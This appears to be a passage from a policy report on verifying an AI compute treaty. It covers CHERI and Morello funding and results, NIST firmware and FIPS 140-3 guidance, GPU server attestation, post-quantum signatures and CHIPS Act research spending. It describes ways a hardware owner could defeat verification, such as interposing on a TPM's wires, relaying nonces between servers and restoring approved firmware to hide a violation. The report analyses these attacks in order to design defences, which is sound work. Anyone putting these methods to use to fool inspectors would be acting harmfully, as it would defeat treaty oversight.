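The University of Cambridge and SRI International, which also built one of the SHIELD tags, started CHERI in 2010 with DARPA's support. Arm, the British company whose processor designs run most mobile phones, joined them in 2014, according to the University of Cambridge (2022). *CHERI and Morello*, a presentation on the project, lists DARPA contracts under SSITH and two earlier programmes, CRASH and MRC.

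Britain took on the expense of putting CHERI into a modern processor. UKRI launched Digital Security by Design in 2019 because it saw a deadlock in the market, in which chip makers would not build hardware that had no software and programmers would not write software for hardware that did not exist. The programme's centrepiece was Morello, a prototype board with one of Arm's server-class processors, to which Arm had added CHERI.

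UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), by the consultancy RSM, gives these contributions:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| UKRI's original investment | £70 million |
| Other government bodies, mainly the science ministry and defence | £30 million |
| Companies' own projects on related technology | £132 million |
| Companies' extra spending on funded projects, mainly by Arm on Morello | £102 million |
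| Companies' promised share of project costs | £4.4 million |

More than half of the £238 million from industry went to the companies' own projects, such as Microsoft's work on small CHERI processors, so the £102 million better reflects what industry spent on the programme itself. UKRI's *Digital security by design*, a web page updated in June 2026, puts industry's contribution at £270 million and adds £13.5 million to the original public investment. The £13.5 million may overlap with the other departments' £30 million.

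### How many attacks would CHERI stop?

In the best-known study, Joly, ElSherei and Amar (2020) of Microsoft's security team reviewed every memory-safety vulnerability reported to the company in 2019 and judged whether CHERI would have blocked it. They concluded that CHERI, combined with other defences, would reliably have stopped at least two thirds of them. The study counted a vulnerability as blocked if Microsoft would no longer have needed to issue a security update for it, according to Grisenthwaite's (2022) slides for Arm.

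Microsoft's *An armful of CHERIs* (2022) reports that bounds checking, together with existing defences, would have stopped about 43% of the vulnerabilities. Adding protection against temporal errors in the heap, the memory that programs request as they run, would have raised this to almost 70%. A verification device would therefore need both kinds of protection.

The study was mostly done on paper, with some testing in an emulator, a program that imitates a CHERI processor. The researchers also wrote working attacks. One used a real bug in a web browser's JavaScript engine. It succeeded, even though the hardware enforced the bounds correctly, because the software had given its capabilities bounds of 16 kilobytes instead of the exact size of each object. Reviewers of a guarantee processor would therefore have to check the code that sets the bounds.

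British officials have sometimes made bolder claims. UKRI's *Digital Security by Design (DSbD) programme outcomes* (2025) states that recompiling software for CHERI would deal with 100% of past memory-safety vulnerabilities, but then reports that analyses found 70% to 100%, depending on the software. The 70% figure agrees better with Microsoft's study and is a safer basis for planning.

From July to October 2020, DARPA tested its SSITH processors with a bug bounty called FETT (Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering), which paid researchers who broke the designs. According to DARPA, nearly 600 people spent more than 13,000 hours on it and made ten successful attacks, and the SSITH teams deployed and verified three fixes during the contest. MeriTalk's *DARPA Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering Bug Bounty Program Highlights Security Successes* reports that seven of the ten vulnerabilities were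 critical and the other three were of high severity. The ten were spread across all the SSITH designs, so the total doesn't measure the security of CHERI alone.

DARPA presented this as a good result, and it probably was for a defence buyer, but a treaty verifier might find it less reassuring. One success per 1,300 hours is about eight months' work for one person, but less than two working days for a team of 100, which a state could easily assemble. The average is only a rough guide, since later flaws would presumably take longer to find.

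The researchers also had only virtual access to the processors (DARPA, 2021), so they could not open a chip, disturb its power supply or measure its emissions. A treaty would need a second contest in which the attackers had physical possession of the chips.

### The cost in code and speed

Programs have to be recompiled for CHERI, and some need changes by hand. UKRI reports that programmers changed from less than 0.1% to 2% of the lines, and that one small university team adapted more than 150 million lines of C and C++. At those rates, a control program of 50,000 lines would need between a few dozen and 1,000 changed lines, which a small team could manage.

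For very large systems, even a small percentage is a lot of work. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues, 2026) reports moving six database systems to Morello and describes the effort as significant. The programme originally hoped that Arm would adopt CHERI in its standard designs and that the main mobile operating systems would follow. According to UKRI's evaluation, this is now unlikely in the medium term, because the software work would be prohibitive without demand from a major supplier.

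CHERI also slows programs down, partly because capabilities are twice the size of pointers and fewer of them fit in a processor's fast memory. CTSRD-CHERI's *Initial results*, from the Cambridge and SRI project, gives the average slowdown on a standard set of tests called SPECint 2006:

| Version | Average slowdown |
|---|---|
| Morello as built | 28.0% |
| With software that avoids a type of jump Morello handles badly | 15.0% |
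| With a fix to the processor design as well | 7.4% |
| With more room to queue data on its way to memory | 5.7% |

The last two results come from modified designs running on programmable chips, so no one has yet measured them on a finished processor. The same team warns in CTSRD-CHERI's *Caveats* that it is hard to predict from a first prototype how later CHERI processors will perform.

Databases slowed down more, by 20% to 60%. Meignan--Masson and colleagues compared this with about 10% for Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), a simpler feature already sold in commercial processors. MTE labels each piece of memory and checks that any pointer to it has a matching label, but a wrong pointer can match by chance. This is a serious weakness against an owner who can try repeatedly, unless the device locks itself after the first mismatch.

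A slowdown of even 28% would hardly matter for a processor that checks updates and signs a few certificates an hour. It would matter more if the processor also had to examine an accelerator's traffic, but specialised circuits would probably examine most of that traffic.

### What happened after the programme ended?

Digital Security by Design produced three prototype boards for research and testing: Morello and two smaller ones, Sonata and Symphony. The programme's main scheme for trying out the technology reached 51 companies, and the programme missed its target of having 200 companies evaluate the boards positively. In July 2025, still no products on the market used its technology.

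Microcontrollers have since become the most promising route to market. These small, cheap processors are built into appliances, vehicles and industrial equipment, and often have only tens or hundreds of kilobytes of memory. Microsoft's *What’s the smallest variety of CHERI?* (2022) describes the company's work on shrinking CHERI to fit them. The result, CHERIoT, is now an open-source project. When it released version 1.0 in November 2025, CHERIoT (2025) announced that the first ICENI chips from the British company SCI Semiconductor were on their way back from the factory, with mass production to follow in 2026. Codasip sells CHERI processor designs that other firms can build into their own chips.

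Progress in 2026 appears to have been slower than the companies hoped. The CHERI Alliance, an industry group launched in November 2024, promotes the technology and helps to standardise it. Its *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (CHERI Alliance, 2026) found that most users were still evaluating CHERI, building prototypes or running early pilots. Software was maturing quickly, but few production chips were available. *CHERI Adoption Programme* (Finney, 2026), an interim summary from that April, put chips at the top of its list of obstacles, including the lack of one that could run Linux. In late 2026, Meignan--Masson and colleagues still described CHERI as available only on research hardware, although they were writing about servers and may not have counted microcontrollers.

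The British government kept funding CHERI after the programme closed. In a contract notice on its procurement site, Find a Tender (2025), it called the technology commercially viable but said that private companies underinvest in memory safety. In May 2025 DSIT offered up to £3 million for companies developing CHERI chips and up to £1.5 million for a partner to help the first customers adopt them. The eventual support for chips and software was up to £21 million, according to UKRI's *£21 million backing for technology to stop cyberattackers*. Three companies share almost £15 million for chips, and five software projects share £6.1 million.

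One of those chip projects is close to what a verifier needs. lowRISC, a non-profit chip designer, is preparing a Linux-capable CHERI processor for high-security platforms such as OpenTitan, an open-source design for a hardware root of trust. It is also working on an open-source secure enclave, an isolated part of a chip for sensitive tasks, according to CHERI Alliance's *Codasip Powers UK Digital Security by Design Innovation Contracts with CHERI Technology*.

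The contract for first customers led to four projects in defence, energy and national security. Ravishankar (2026), in *CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme*, said they were due to begin in April 2026 and aimed to reach TRL 8, one step below proven use. One is WiredGlass, a device that isolates the displays used for high-security work. In all four projects, the owner of the equipment wants the protection to work.

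### A good fit for the processor that signs

CHERI suits a guarantee processor better than it suits most of the products it was meant for. The processor is small, its makers can design it freely, and it has no decades-old software to carry over. CHERIoT's designs are open source, so two rival states could read every line before agreeing to use them. CHERI adds some circuits for the inspectors to check, but the extra work seems reasonable on a chip this small.

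The lack of old software also weakens the case for CHERI. Much of its appeal is that it protects existing C and C++ code, but a new program could be written in Rust, which prevents most memory errors without special hardware. Memory errors fell from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities over six years as Google moved to safer languages, according to *CHERI under Fault Injection* (Schreyer, 2026), a thesis carried out at the telecoms company Ericsson. A sensible design might use both, with Rust for new code and CHERI to contain any borrowed encryption or networking library.

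A malicious library is harder to contain than a faulty one. A state that helped to write the firmware could hide hostile code in a library. *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues, 2026) tested malicious libraries on the two main operating systems for Morello and found four ways around the compartments. In the final demonstration, a malicious library obtained a private key from the main program. Anyone who stole a guarantee processor's key this way could sign any certificate.

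The attacks relied on how the operating systems load libraries and on capabilities left behind in memory, and the researchers propose fixes for both. A guarantee processor could avoid part of the problem by loading all its software as a single fixed program. But even with compartments, each side would still need to review all of the firmware.

### What the owner could still do

CHERI's designers left physical attacks out of their threat model, and so did Arm for Morello. Schreyer used an emulator to imitate physical faults, such as a stored bit changing its value or the processor skipping a check. One or two precisely placed faults defeated CHERI's protection in each of four types of attack.

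An emulator can place a fault exactly where the researcher wants it. Someone attacking a real chip with a laser or a voltage spike would miss many times, so Schreyer treats the results as a lower limit on the effort required. CHERI also made attacks harder, because none of these attacks worked without a fault. But a state could practise on its own chips first. Schreyer suggests error-correcting memory, repeated checks and protection against physical tampering. CHERI would therefore have to go inside a tamper-responding enclosure rather than replace one.

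An owner could also cheat without breaking any of CHERI's rules, because CHERI controls which memory a program may use but doesn't check the program's purpose. A false declaration of the right length passes every bounds check, and so does an approved update with a backdoor.

For the same reason, CHERI cannot show how much computation an accelerator has done. A training run could go ten times over an agreed cap without accessing any memory that it shouldn't. The British programme's closest approach to AI hardware was a university project called CAPcelerate, which investigated how to extend capabilities to systems that contain accelerators, including those for AI. The project dealt with protection, such as keeping an accelerator out of another program's memory. The count of operations would still have to come from an interlock or a network tap, and CHERI would help protect the software that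 adds it up.

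## What can NIST's guidance on firmware and roots of trust establish about an AI server?

CHERI protects firmware while it runs, but a verifier also needs to know which firmware a machine started with. NIST has published guidance on this since 2011. An owner who follows it has a good chance of noticing if someone else alters a server. If the owner alters it, a verifier can learn much less from the same checks, because the owner controls many of the settings they depend on.

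### Voluntary advice, backed by a large customer

NIST's security guidance is voluntary for companies, and one change in the December revision of its draft security profile for chip factories was meant to make this clearer (NIST, 2026). The guidance matters commercially because federal agencies must follow the standards that the Secretary of Commerce makes binding, and few large computer makers want to lose the American government as a customer.

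Under FIPS 140-3, the standard for cryptographic hardware and software, a manufacturer pays an accredited laboratory to test its product, then NIST and its Canadian counterpart review the results and issue a certificate. Agencies that encrypt sensitive information generally have to buy certified products. NIST appears to run no comparable scheme for its firmware guidance, so buyers mostly rely on vendors' own claims that they follow it.

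NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026) lists procurement requirements and pilot programmes among the priorities of participants at the agency's January 2026 workshop, along with attestation and continuous testing throughout a chip's life. NIST also manages CHIPS Act research funds and hosts CAISI, a centre that tests AI models, but the firmware guidance comes from its computer security staff.

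### From the BIOS to every controller on the board

NIST began with the BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer's main processor. Its first guide, SP 800-147, dealt with unauthorised changes to the BIOS on PCs, as ND-ISAC's *NIST SP 800-147* summarises. NIST (2012) then drafted a version for servers. Another guide, SP 800-155, covered measuring the BIOS, and Eclypsium's *Supply Chain Security for Enterprise Infrastructure* lists it among NIST's main documents on firmware. A distant verifier needs measurement most, but NIST issued that guide as a draft in 2011 and does not appear to have finished it.

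SP 800-193, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, extended the advice to the rest of the machine. The public draft (Regenscheid, 2017) notes that a computer may contain tens or hundreds of small controllers, each with its own firmware. The draft covers network cards, disks, management controllers, power supplies and some fans, as well as GPUs, which it describes mainly as the devices that run a display. NIST released the final version in May 2018 and does not appear to have revised it since.

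Regenscheid was mainly worried about destructive attacks, such as malware that wipes a company's firmware and leaves its computers unable to start. The defence has three parts, each with its own root of trust:

| Part | What the root of trust does | Value to a treaty verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Holds a public key and installs an update only if the matching private key signed it | Keeps out firmware that no approved party signed |
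| Detection | Checks the firmware's signature or digest before the firmware runs | Can supply the evidence for a report |
| Recovery | Finds a clean copy, checks its signature and reinstalls it | Small, and it may erase evidence |

Some parts are too simple to have their own root of trust. The draft lets such a part, called a symbiont, depend on a more capable part, called its host. A server maker could therefore protect an old network card by adding a chip that checks the card's firmware.

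None of this makes the root of trust trustworthy. Regenscheid defines it as something whose misbehaviour cannot be detected, and leaves the vendor responsible for its quality. That is reasonable advice for a company that has chosen its vendor, but a state that suspects the vendor would want the root of trust to be a chip it could inspect, like the small one described earlier.

### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

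All of these signatures depend on secret keys, and FIPS 140-3 is NIST's main standard for protecting them. Its four levels differ in several ways, but the physical requirements matter most here:

| Level | Physical protection | Value when the owner is the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts | None |
| 2 | Coatings or seals that show signs of interference | Useful only if inspectors examine them |
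| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases keys when someone opens a cover | Stops simple attacks, but a laboratory may find another way in |
| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any side, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | Closest to what a treaty needs |

A certificate applies only to the module that the manufacturer submitted. A server might have a Level 3 module for its disk-encryption keys and also contain an accelerator that no laboratory has tested. Even at Level 4, the laboratory checks a product against a fixed list of requirements, with far less time and money than a state could spend.

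China might also reject a certificate from laboratories accredited by the United States and Canada. It has its own standard algorithms and certification system. The United States and China could require both certificates, or each run the same tests and compare results. Each side would learn more from the second option, although neither would want to reveal its best attacks.

### A parts list that the server carries with it

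Firmware checks do not show whether someone has replaced a part. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype that addresses this problem. NIST built it with Dell, HP, Intel, the disk maker Seagate, the NSA and others.

In each computer, the manufacturer stores a signed record that ties the computer's identity to a description of its parts. The customer checks the signature on delivery, then compares the description with the installed parts. Staff can repeat the comparison while the computer is in use. The project tested laptops and general-purpose servers, and the same method could list the identities of the eight accelerators in an AI server.

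Under a treaty, the list would make it harder for an owner to secretly move accelerators between servers. But Boyens and colleagues expect that a customer's own IT department may sometimes create the records. This is convenient after a repair, but it would also let a dishonest owner swap an accelerator and sign a new list to match. A verifier would therefore need someone other than the owner to sign every change. Checking a server against its list also relies largely on software that reads the identity each part reports, so a part that can imitate another's identity will pass.

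### Starting one GPU server

Designs differ, but a server with eight accelerators and eight network cards might start as follows:

1. The management controller starts first. This is a small computer that lets staff run the server remotely, even when the main processor is off. In some designs, a separate root-of-trust chip checks the controller's firmware and the boot firmware before either can run. TianoCore's *Understanding the UEFI Secure Boot Chain* (2021) includes the start-up sequence for one such design, Cerberus.
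2. The main processor starts its boot firmware, the modern equivalent of the BIOS. Each piece of firmware measures the next piece before running it, and sends the measurement to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys and measurements.
3. The boot firmware finds the network cards and accelerators. Some cards carry start-up code for the main processor to run, so the boot firmware measures that code as well.
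4. Each accelerator also starts firmware on its own internal controllers, which the main processor cannot see directly. The accelerator's root of trust checks and measures this firmware. A network card does the same if it has a root of trust.
5. The boot firmware uses secure boot to check the program that loads the operating system. Before this feature existed, as the US Department of Defense explains in guidance on the subject, any program in the right format could run at this point, which gave malware a way to start before the antivirus software. The operating system then loads the accelerators' driver.
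6. The inspector sends a nonce, and every device with a signing key returns a report.

The TPM has little storage, so it combines many measurements into one value. If *R* is the value in one of its registers, *m* is a new measurement and *H* is a hash function, which turns any input into a short digest, the TPM calculates

*R*<sub>new</sub> = *H*(*R*<sub>old</sub> ‖ *m*),

where ‖ means that the two numbers are joined end to end. After three measurements, the register holds *H*(*H*(*H*(0 ‖ *m*<sub>1</sub>) ‖ *m*<sub>2</sub>) ‖ *m*<sub>3</sub>). Changing any measurement, or their order, changes the result. Software can add to the register but cannot undo an entry, and the value returns to its starting point only when the server restarts.

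The server also keeps an ordinary list of the measurements. The inspector repeats the calculation from this list and checks that the result matches the value the TPM signed. She can then look up each measurement separately.

| Part of the server | What measures it | Whose key signs the report | Where the reference values come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management controller | Separate root-of-trust chip | That chip | Server maker |
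| Boot firmware and the cards' start-up code | Earlier boot firmware | TPM | Server maker and card makers |
| Operating system | Boot firmware, then the operating system's loader | TPM | Supplier of the operating system |
| Accelerator firmware and driver | Accelerator's root of trust | Accelerator | NVIDIA or another chip maker |
| Network card firmware | Card's root of trust, if it has one | Network card | Card maker |

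In this example she receives 18 reports: one from the TPM, one from the chip that protects the management controller, and one from each accelerator and network card.

### What 18 good reports would tell her

If every signature is valid and every measurement matches, the inspector can conclude that devices holding the right keys started with firmware on her list. She can repeat this check on many servers at almost no cost. A million accelerators would need 125,000 such servers. Suppose 1,000 of those servers were running altered firmware and she challenged a random 1% of all servers each day. Her chance of missing every altered server on a given day would be about 0.99<sup>1,000</sup>, or one in 23,000. She could not destroy chips or open servers often enough to check so many machines.

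All of that assumes that the altered servers report accurate measurements. With some TPMs, an owner can falsify the measurements fairly cheaply. A TPM records whatever measurements the processor sends, without examining the firmware itself. If the TPM is a separate chip on the circuit board, the owner can fit a small device to the wires between it and the processor, run altered firmware, and send the TPM the measurements of the approved version. The TPM will then put a genuine signature on the false measurements. Putting the TPM inside the processor makes this much harder.

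The owner might also combine reports from several machines. Each of the 18 reports has its own key, and the inspector cannot tell from the keys alone whether the parts are in the same server. One approved server could supply the TPM's report while accelerators in another building supplied theirs. The inspector can use the signed parts list to check that all 18 identities belong to the same server, but the owner could still relay the nonce between buildings.

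Some parts may send no report. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a demonstration with NVIDIA of how an attacker who compromised AI infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it. Eclypsium sells products for this problem, so it has an interest in publicizing it. But the general point is consistent with Regenscheid's long list of controllers, many of which are outside the usual measurements.

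Even an accurate measurement only identifies a file and does not show what the file does. NVIDIA's customers have had to ask on its developer forum what the driver measurements cover. To check what the code does, a rival government would want to read the source, compile it independently and obtain the same digest. But chip makers keep most of this code secret, and compiling a program twice often produces slightly different files unless its developers take care to prevent this.

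Approved firmware can also contain mistakes. In October 2026, *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* (Harper, 2026) reported a buffer overflow in server boot firmware, the type of error that CHERI is designed to stop. A vulnerable server would have passed the inspector's check until the maker withdrew the flawed version from its reference values. An owner who wanted control of the machine could prefer to keep that version.

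Companies are also trying to collect evidence after start-up. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation* that AMD, Intel, Microsoft and two other organisations developed TRACE, an open standard for proving how AI agents run, and handed it to the Linux Foundation. TRACE could make run-time reports more common, although it is meant for businesses that deploy agents and would still depend on the hardware's keys.

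Some reports from honest owners would also fail to match, because of a late update or a replaced card. At 18 reports per server, a full check of 125,000 servers produces 2.25 million reports. If one in a thousand failed to match for these reasons, the inspector would have 2,250 cases to explain.

### When the owner can press the button

SP 800-193 separates an update's authenticity from permission to install it. The manufacturer normally signs the update, and the owner normally decides whether to install it. Both rules make sense if the owner wants the server to be secure.

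The draft also allows an owner to bypass the signature check. Some devices accept new firmware when a person proves that they are standing beside the machine, for instance by pressing a button or moving a connector on the circuit board. This is a useful way to rescue a damaged server because malware cannot perform the physical step, but the owner of a data centre can. An administrator could also use this method to install an old version with a known flaw on a device that normally blocks downgrades. Regenscheid acknowledges the danger from rogue administrators but places defences against them outside the document's scope.

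In the draft, "immutable" means that no one can change the code through the normal methods for a device in use, which is a narrower meaning than an inspector might expect. The manufacturer may still be able to change the code with service tools connected directly to the machine, and a state that controlled the manufacturer could use those tools.

An owner could also use firmware recovery to hide a violation. They might install altered firmware, train a forbidden model for three weeks, then have the server restore its approved firmware before the next inspection. Regenscheid warns that recovery can overwrite evidence of an attack and recommends keeping a copy of the altered firmware where practical, but a dishonest owner would not want to keep one.

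Frequent, unpredictable challenges would make this trick risky if the server had to answer faster than it could restart. A modern TPM's report also includes a signed count of restarts, so the inspector could ask why a server had restarted twice when its owner had declared no maintenance. Most restarts have innocent causes, but the count would help her decide which servers to investigate.

If the owner were the suspect, the guidance would need different answers to several basic questions:

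| Question | Usual answer | Answer a treaty would need |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves an update? | The owner, once the manufacturer has signed it | Several signers, including both states |
| Can a person at the machine override the checks? | Sometimes | No, or the override permanently erases the attestation key |
| Who decides what happens after a failed check? | The owner's administrator | A fixed rule that no administrator can change |
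| What happens during recovery? | The device restores a clean copy and may overwrite the old one | It first saves the old copy and sends a record to the verifier |
| Who publishes the reference values? | The manufacturer | Both states, after reviewing and compiling the code |
| Who keeps the log? | The owner | The verifier also receives a copy as events happen |
| Who puts the secret key in the device? | The manufacturer | The device creates its own key while both states watch |

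Most of these changes require little new science. They give familiar keys and permissions to different people, and FlexHEG already includes updates that need several signatures. But an owner with physical access can attack any rule by attacking the chip that enforces it. A new version of SP 800-193 for treaties would therefore have to require Level 4 protection, or something close to it, for the chips that sign the reports. Data centres would also lose some of their ability to repair a broken server quickly, one of the main benefits the guidance was written to provide.

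### Keys that outlast their mathematics

A root of trust is hard to attack partly because it is hard to change. Its signature-checking program is often stored in permanent memory, and the manufacturer's public key, or a digest of it, may be in fuses that no one can reset. Being hard to change becomes a weakness if mathematicians find a way to forge the signatures while the chip is still in use.

The 2017 draft of SP 800-193 requires signatures from the FIPS 186-4 standard with a strength of at least 112 bits, meaning that the best known attack would take around 2<sup>112</sup> steps. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break all three types of signature the standard offered. Regenscheid also noted that a manufacturer that can replace the keys can recover from a theft, but an attacker may find a way to replace them too.

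On 5 December 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at each company had found these mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithm and are keeping their methods secret. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

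NVIDIA gives each H100 a 384-bit elliptic-curve key, which is not post-quantum. The companies have not disclosed whether this type of key is affected, so we cannot conclude that anyone can now forge an H100's reports.

The possibility of a mathematical break matters more to a treaty than to most users because it would bypass every physical defence. An owner could calculate an accelerator's secret key from its public key and sign false reports on an ordinary computer. No one would have to open a sealed box, so tamper sensors would record nothing. If the owner could also forge the manufacturer's signature, one false update would pass the checks on every accelerator that trusted the manufacturer's key.

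Old reports would also become unreliable as evidence. An owner could forge reports for previous years, or claim that the verifier had forged a real report that revealed cheating. To prevent such disputes, the two states could exchange a hash of all the reports at the end of each day. Neither could then change the archive without the other noticing, as long as the hash function remained secure.

NIST already has replacements. Its main new signature standard, ML-DSA, relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Another, SLH-DSA, relies only on hash functions. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's approach to the change, including for signed software and cryptographic hardware, and supports an executive order directing agencies to move their most sensitive systems first.

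The new signatures are larger, but a data centre can easily handle them. The strongest version of ML-DSA produces a signature of 4,627 bytes, about 48 times the size of an H100-type signature. Reports from a million accelerators would contain 4.6 gigabytes of signatures, which would fit on a memory stick. The main expense is changing the chips that create and check the signatures.

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster, according to *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that a deadline in the NSA's list of approved algorithms falls on 1 January 2027, and that the agency wants systems that can change algorithms easily. Eight companies backed the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement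 on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). They included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which own many of the world's accelerators, but NVIDIA was not among them.

Being able to change algorithms easily helps an owner who wants to stay secure, but under a treaty, whoever could change the algorithm could also weaken it. A safer design would build two signature schemes into the root of trust, one based on lattices and the other on hash functions, and accept firmware only if both signatures were valid. A cheater would then have to break both schemes. The two states could even choose one each. Researchers are testing the new schemes too, as Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography show, although Anthropic said the new weaknesses were unrelated to those papers. SLH-DSA, a hash-based scheme, is slow and its signatures are large, but a device that checks firmware only when it starts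 or updates can tolerate both.

Accelerators already in use are a harder problem. A software update may be able to change the roots of trust in some of them, but replacing the rest would be extremely expensive, as Baker and colleagues' figure of $120 billion for four million H100s suggests. The host-and-symbiont arrangement in SP 800-193 offers a partial remedy. A new chip beside the accelerator could check its firmware with a post-quantum signature before letting it start, then add a post-quantum signature to its reports. But if the owner could forge the accelerator's old key, the new chip could not distinguish a real accelerator from an imitation. The two would therefore have to be sealed in the same box with an inspector present.

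## What place did security have in the CHIPS Act research institutions?

Sealed boxes and verification chips would need prototypes, but few verification researchers can get time on a chip-making line or in a packaging plant. The CHIPS Act of 2022 was supposed to improve access to both. It gave the Department of Commerce $11 billion for research and the Pentagon about $2 billion for a network of regional hubs. Chip security was on the official list of subjects from the start, but it received very little of the money that outsiders can trace. Commerce has since closed most of the act's research institutions.

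### How the research money was divided

A defence law for fiscal year 2021 had already set out what the Commerce Department's programmes should do, and the CHIPS Act funded them. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

| Programme | Who ran it | Money | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Semiconductor Technology Center | Natcast, a non-profit | Up to $7.4 billion | Shared research and prototyping facilities, training, an investment fund |
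| National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program | Commerce | Three awards of $100 million | Better ways to join several chips in one package |
| Metrology (the science of measurement) | NIST | $347 million spent on its own projects by December 2025 | Better measurements for making chips |
| Manufacturing institute | Semiconductor Research Corporation, a non-profit | $285 million | "Digital twins", computer models of production lines that update from live data |
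| Microelectronics Commons | The Pentagon, through eight hubs | $2 billion | Moving new chip technology from the laboratory to the factory |

The metrology budget is uncertain. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Semiconductor R&D Programs* (2025) gives $252 million, citing the Commerce Department's inspector general, while EMSNow's *Tracking the Progress of the CHIPS R&D Programs* gives a planned allocation of about $519 million. NIST has already spent more than $252 million, so that cannot be the whole budget. The $2 billion figure for the Commons also comes from EMSNow. The Pentagon first committed $238 million of that money to the hubs.

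The Act's largest sum for a programme with security in its name was for manufacturing, not research. Congress told Commerce to set aside $3.5 billion of the $39 billion in factory funding for Secure Enclave, which is meant to guarantee the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies a supply of advanced chips. The programme is unrelated to the isolated part of a chip described earlier, which is also called a secure enclave.

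### Security in the plans and in the awards

The 2021 law directed the Center to emphasise four technical areas, the fourth of which was "metrology for security and supply chain verification". Verification here most naturally means finding out where a chip came from, not checking what its owner does with it. Natcast's *NSTC Strategic Plan FY2025-2027* (2024) set three main goals, which were extending American leadership, making prototypes cheaper and faster, and training workers, but did not include security among them. Natcast closed before it had distributed most of its money, so security's share can't be meaningfully calculated.

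None of the packaging programme's $300 million was for security. Its three awards were for glass-core packages, a silicon-core substrate (the base that carries the chips), and a technique for building packages at the scale of a whole wafer. None had tamper protection as its stated purpose. A better substrate might one day carry the fine wires of a tamper-detecting mesh, but the awards did not fund work on this.

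The manufacturing institute's link to security was even weaker. A digital twin models how a production line should behave, so it could help reveal unexplained changes of the kind the Pentagon's quantifiable-assurance project looked for. But the Semiconductor Research Corporation promoted the technology as a way to cut costs by more than 35% and raise yields by 40%.

Security had its clearest place on paper in the metrology programme. In 2022 NIST organised the programme around seven "grand challenges", the last being the security and provenance of chips. FedScoop quotes the agency's reasons, which included counterfeiting, stolen designs, reverse engineering and malicious circuits. The following year, NIST put measurements for supply-chain trust first in a list of ten priority areas.

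The funding went to challenges other than security. *Inside CHIPS Metrology* (Chiaramonti Debay, Tao and colleagues, 2024) reported 29 projects worth over $109 million, all under three of those challenges. *Updates on CHIPS Metrology Program*, by the programme's director, Dowell, later counted more than 40 projects worth over $190 million, in six of the seven challenges. Dowell did not name the challenge that had no projects, but NIST's *Grand Challenge 7*, a web page meant to list the security projects, lists none.

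| Group of projects | Total | Filed under security and provenance |
|---|---|---|
| NIST projects, January 2024 | 29 | 0 |
| NIST projects, about September 2024 | More than 40 | Apparently 0 |
| Small-business awards, September 2024 | 17 | 1, judging by its description |
| NIST projects, May 2026 | 65 | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because GAO found that the 65 projects together matched all seven challenges. NIST may have added a security project that is missing from its website, or GAO may have counted projects that touch on security but belong to another challenge. One such project, filed under packaging, is building an X-ray instrument to image chips in three dimensions for manufacturing and security. It was one of the original 29, whose budgets averaged about $3.8 million.

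The call for the small-business awards listed "novel assurance and provenance technologies" as one of its four subjects. NIST's *CHIPS Metrology Program Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR)* put the expected funding at up to about $54 million, but the first round totaled only $4.8 million for 17 winners, or about $280,000 each if the awards were of equal size. According to NIST, one winner, The Provenance Chain Network in Oregon, was to develop a system of digital credentials for tracking chips through the supply chain. As of May 2026, officials had not decided whether to offer follow-on funding.

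The Pentagon appears to have published no breakdown of the Commons' $2 billion by subject, so security's share is unknown. It was probably larger than in Commerce's programmes, because secure edge computing was one of the Commons' main technical areas. "Edge" devices work outside data centres, in equipment such as aircraft and sensors, where an enemy might capture them. Idaho Scientific's $7.8 million hardened processor fits this description. An enemy who captures such a device has physical possession of the chip, which is closer to a treaty's threat model than anything in Commerce's plans, although, unlike under a treaty, the original owner still wants the protection to work.

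The Pentagon's section of the law also treats security as a matter of choosing suppliers. The text published by govinfo refers to companies that the security agencies approve as an acceptable risk, taking into account any foreign ownership and weaknesses in their supply chains. This is a sensible way to choose a defence contractor, but it would not help two rival governments agree on a manufacturer, since each would reject the other's choice on these grounds.

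### Useful measurements that nobody filed under security

Projects in the metrology programme that are not labelled as security could also contribute to verification, because a treaty inspector, like a chip manufacturer looking for defects, needs to see very small structures accurately.

NIST's work on atom probe tomography may be the most relevant example. An atom probe pulls atoms off a tiny needle of material, identifies each one, and reconstructs where it had been. Chiaramonti Debay and colleagues give a resolution finer than a nanometre and a sensitivity of parts per million, and say the technique can measure the concentration of dopants, the impurities deliberately added to silicon. Hidden changes to dopants remain the main technical objection to a chip that both sides inspect.

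Atom probes examine regions only nanometres across and destroy the sample, so they could not search a whole chip. They could settle a dispute about a transistor that another test had flagged. An inspector might also use them on a few randomly chosen transistors, but a careful attacker would alter very few, so the inspector would probably miss them.

Another project aims to improve a microscope that detects the faint light given off by working circuits. The microscope could help an inspector compare a running chip with its design, or an owner's laboratory find out what a verification chip is doing. Governments that fund better inspection tools should expect them to improve attacks as well.

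### Why Commerce closed Natcast

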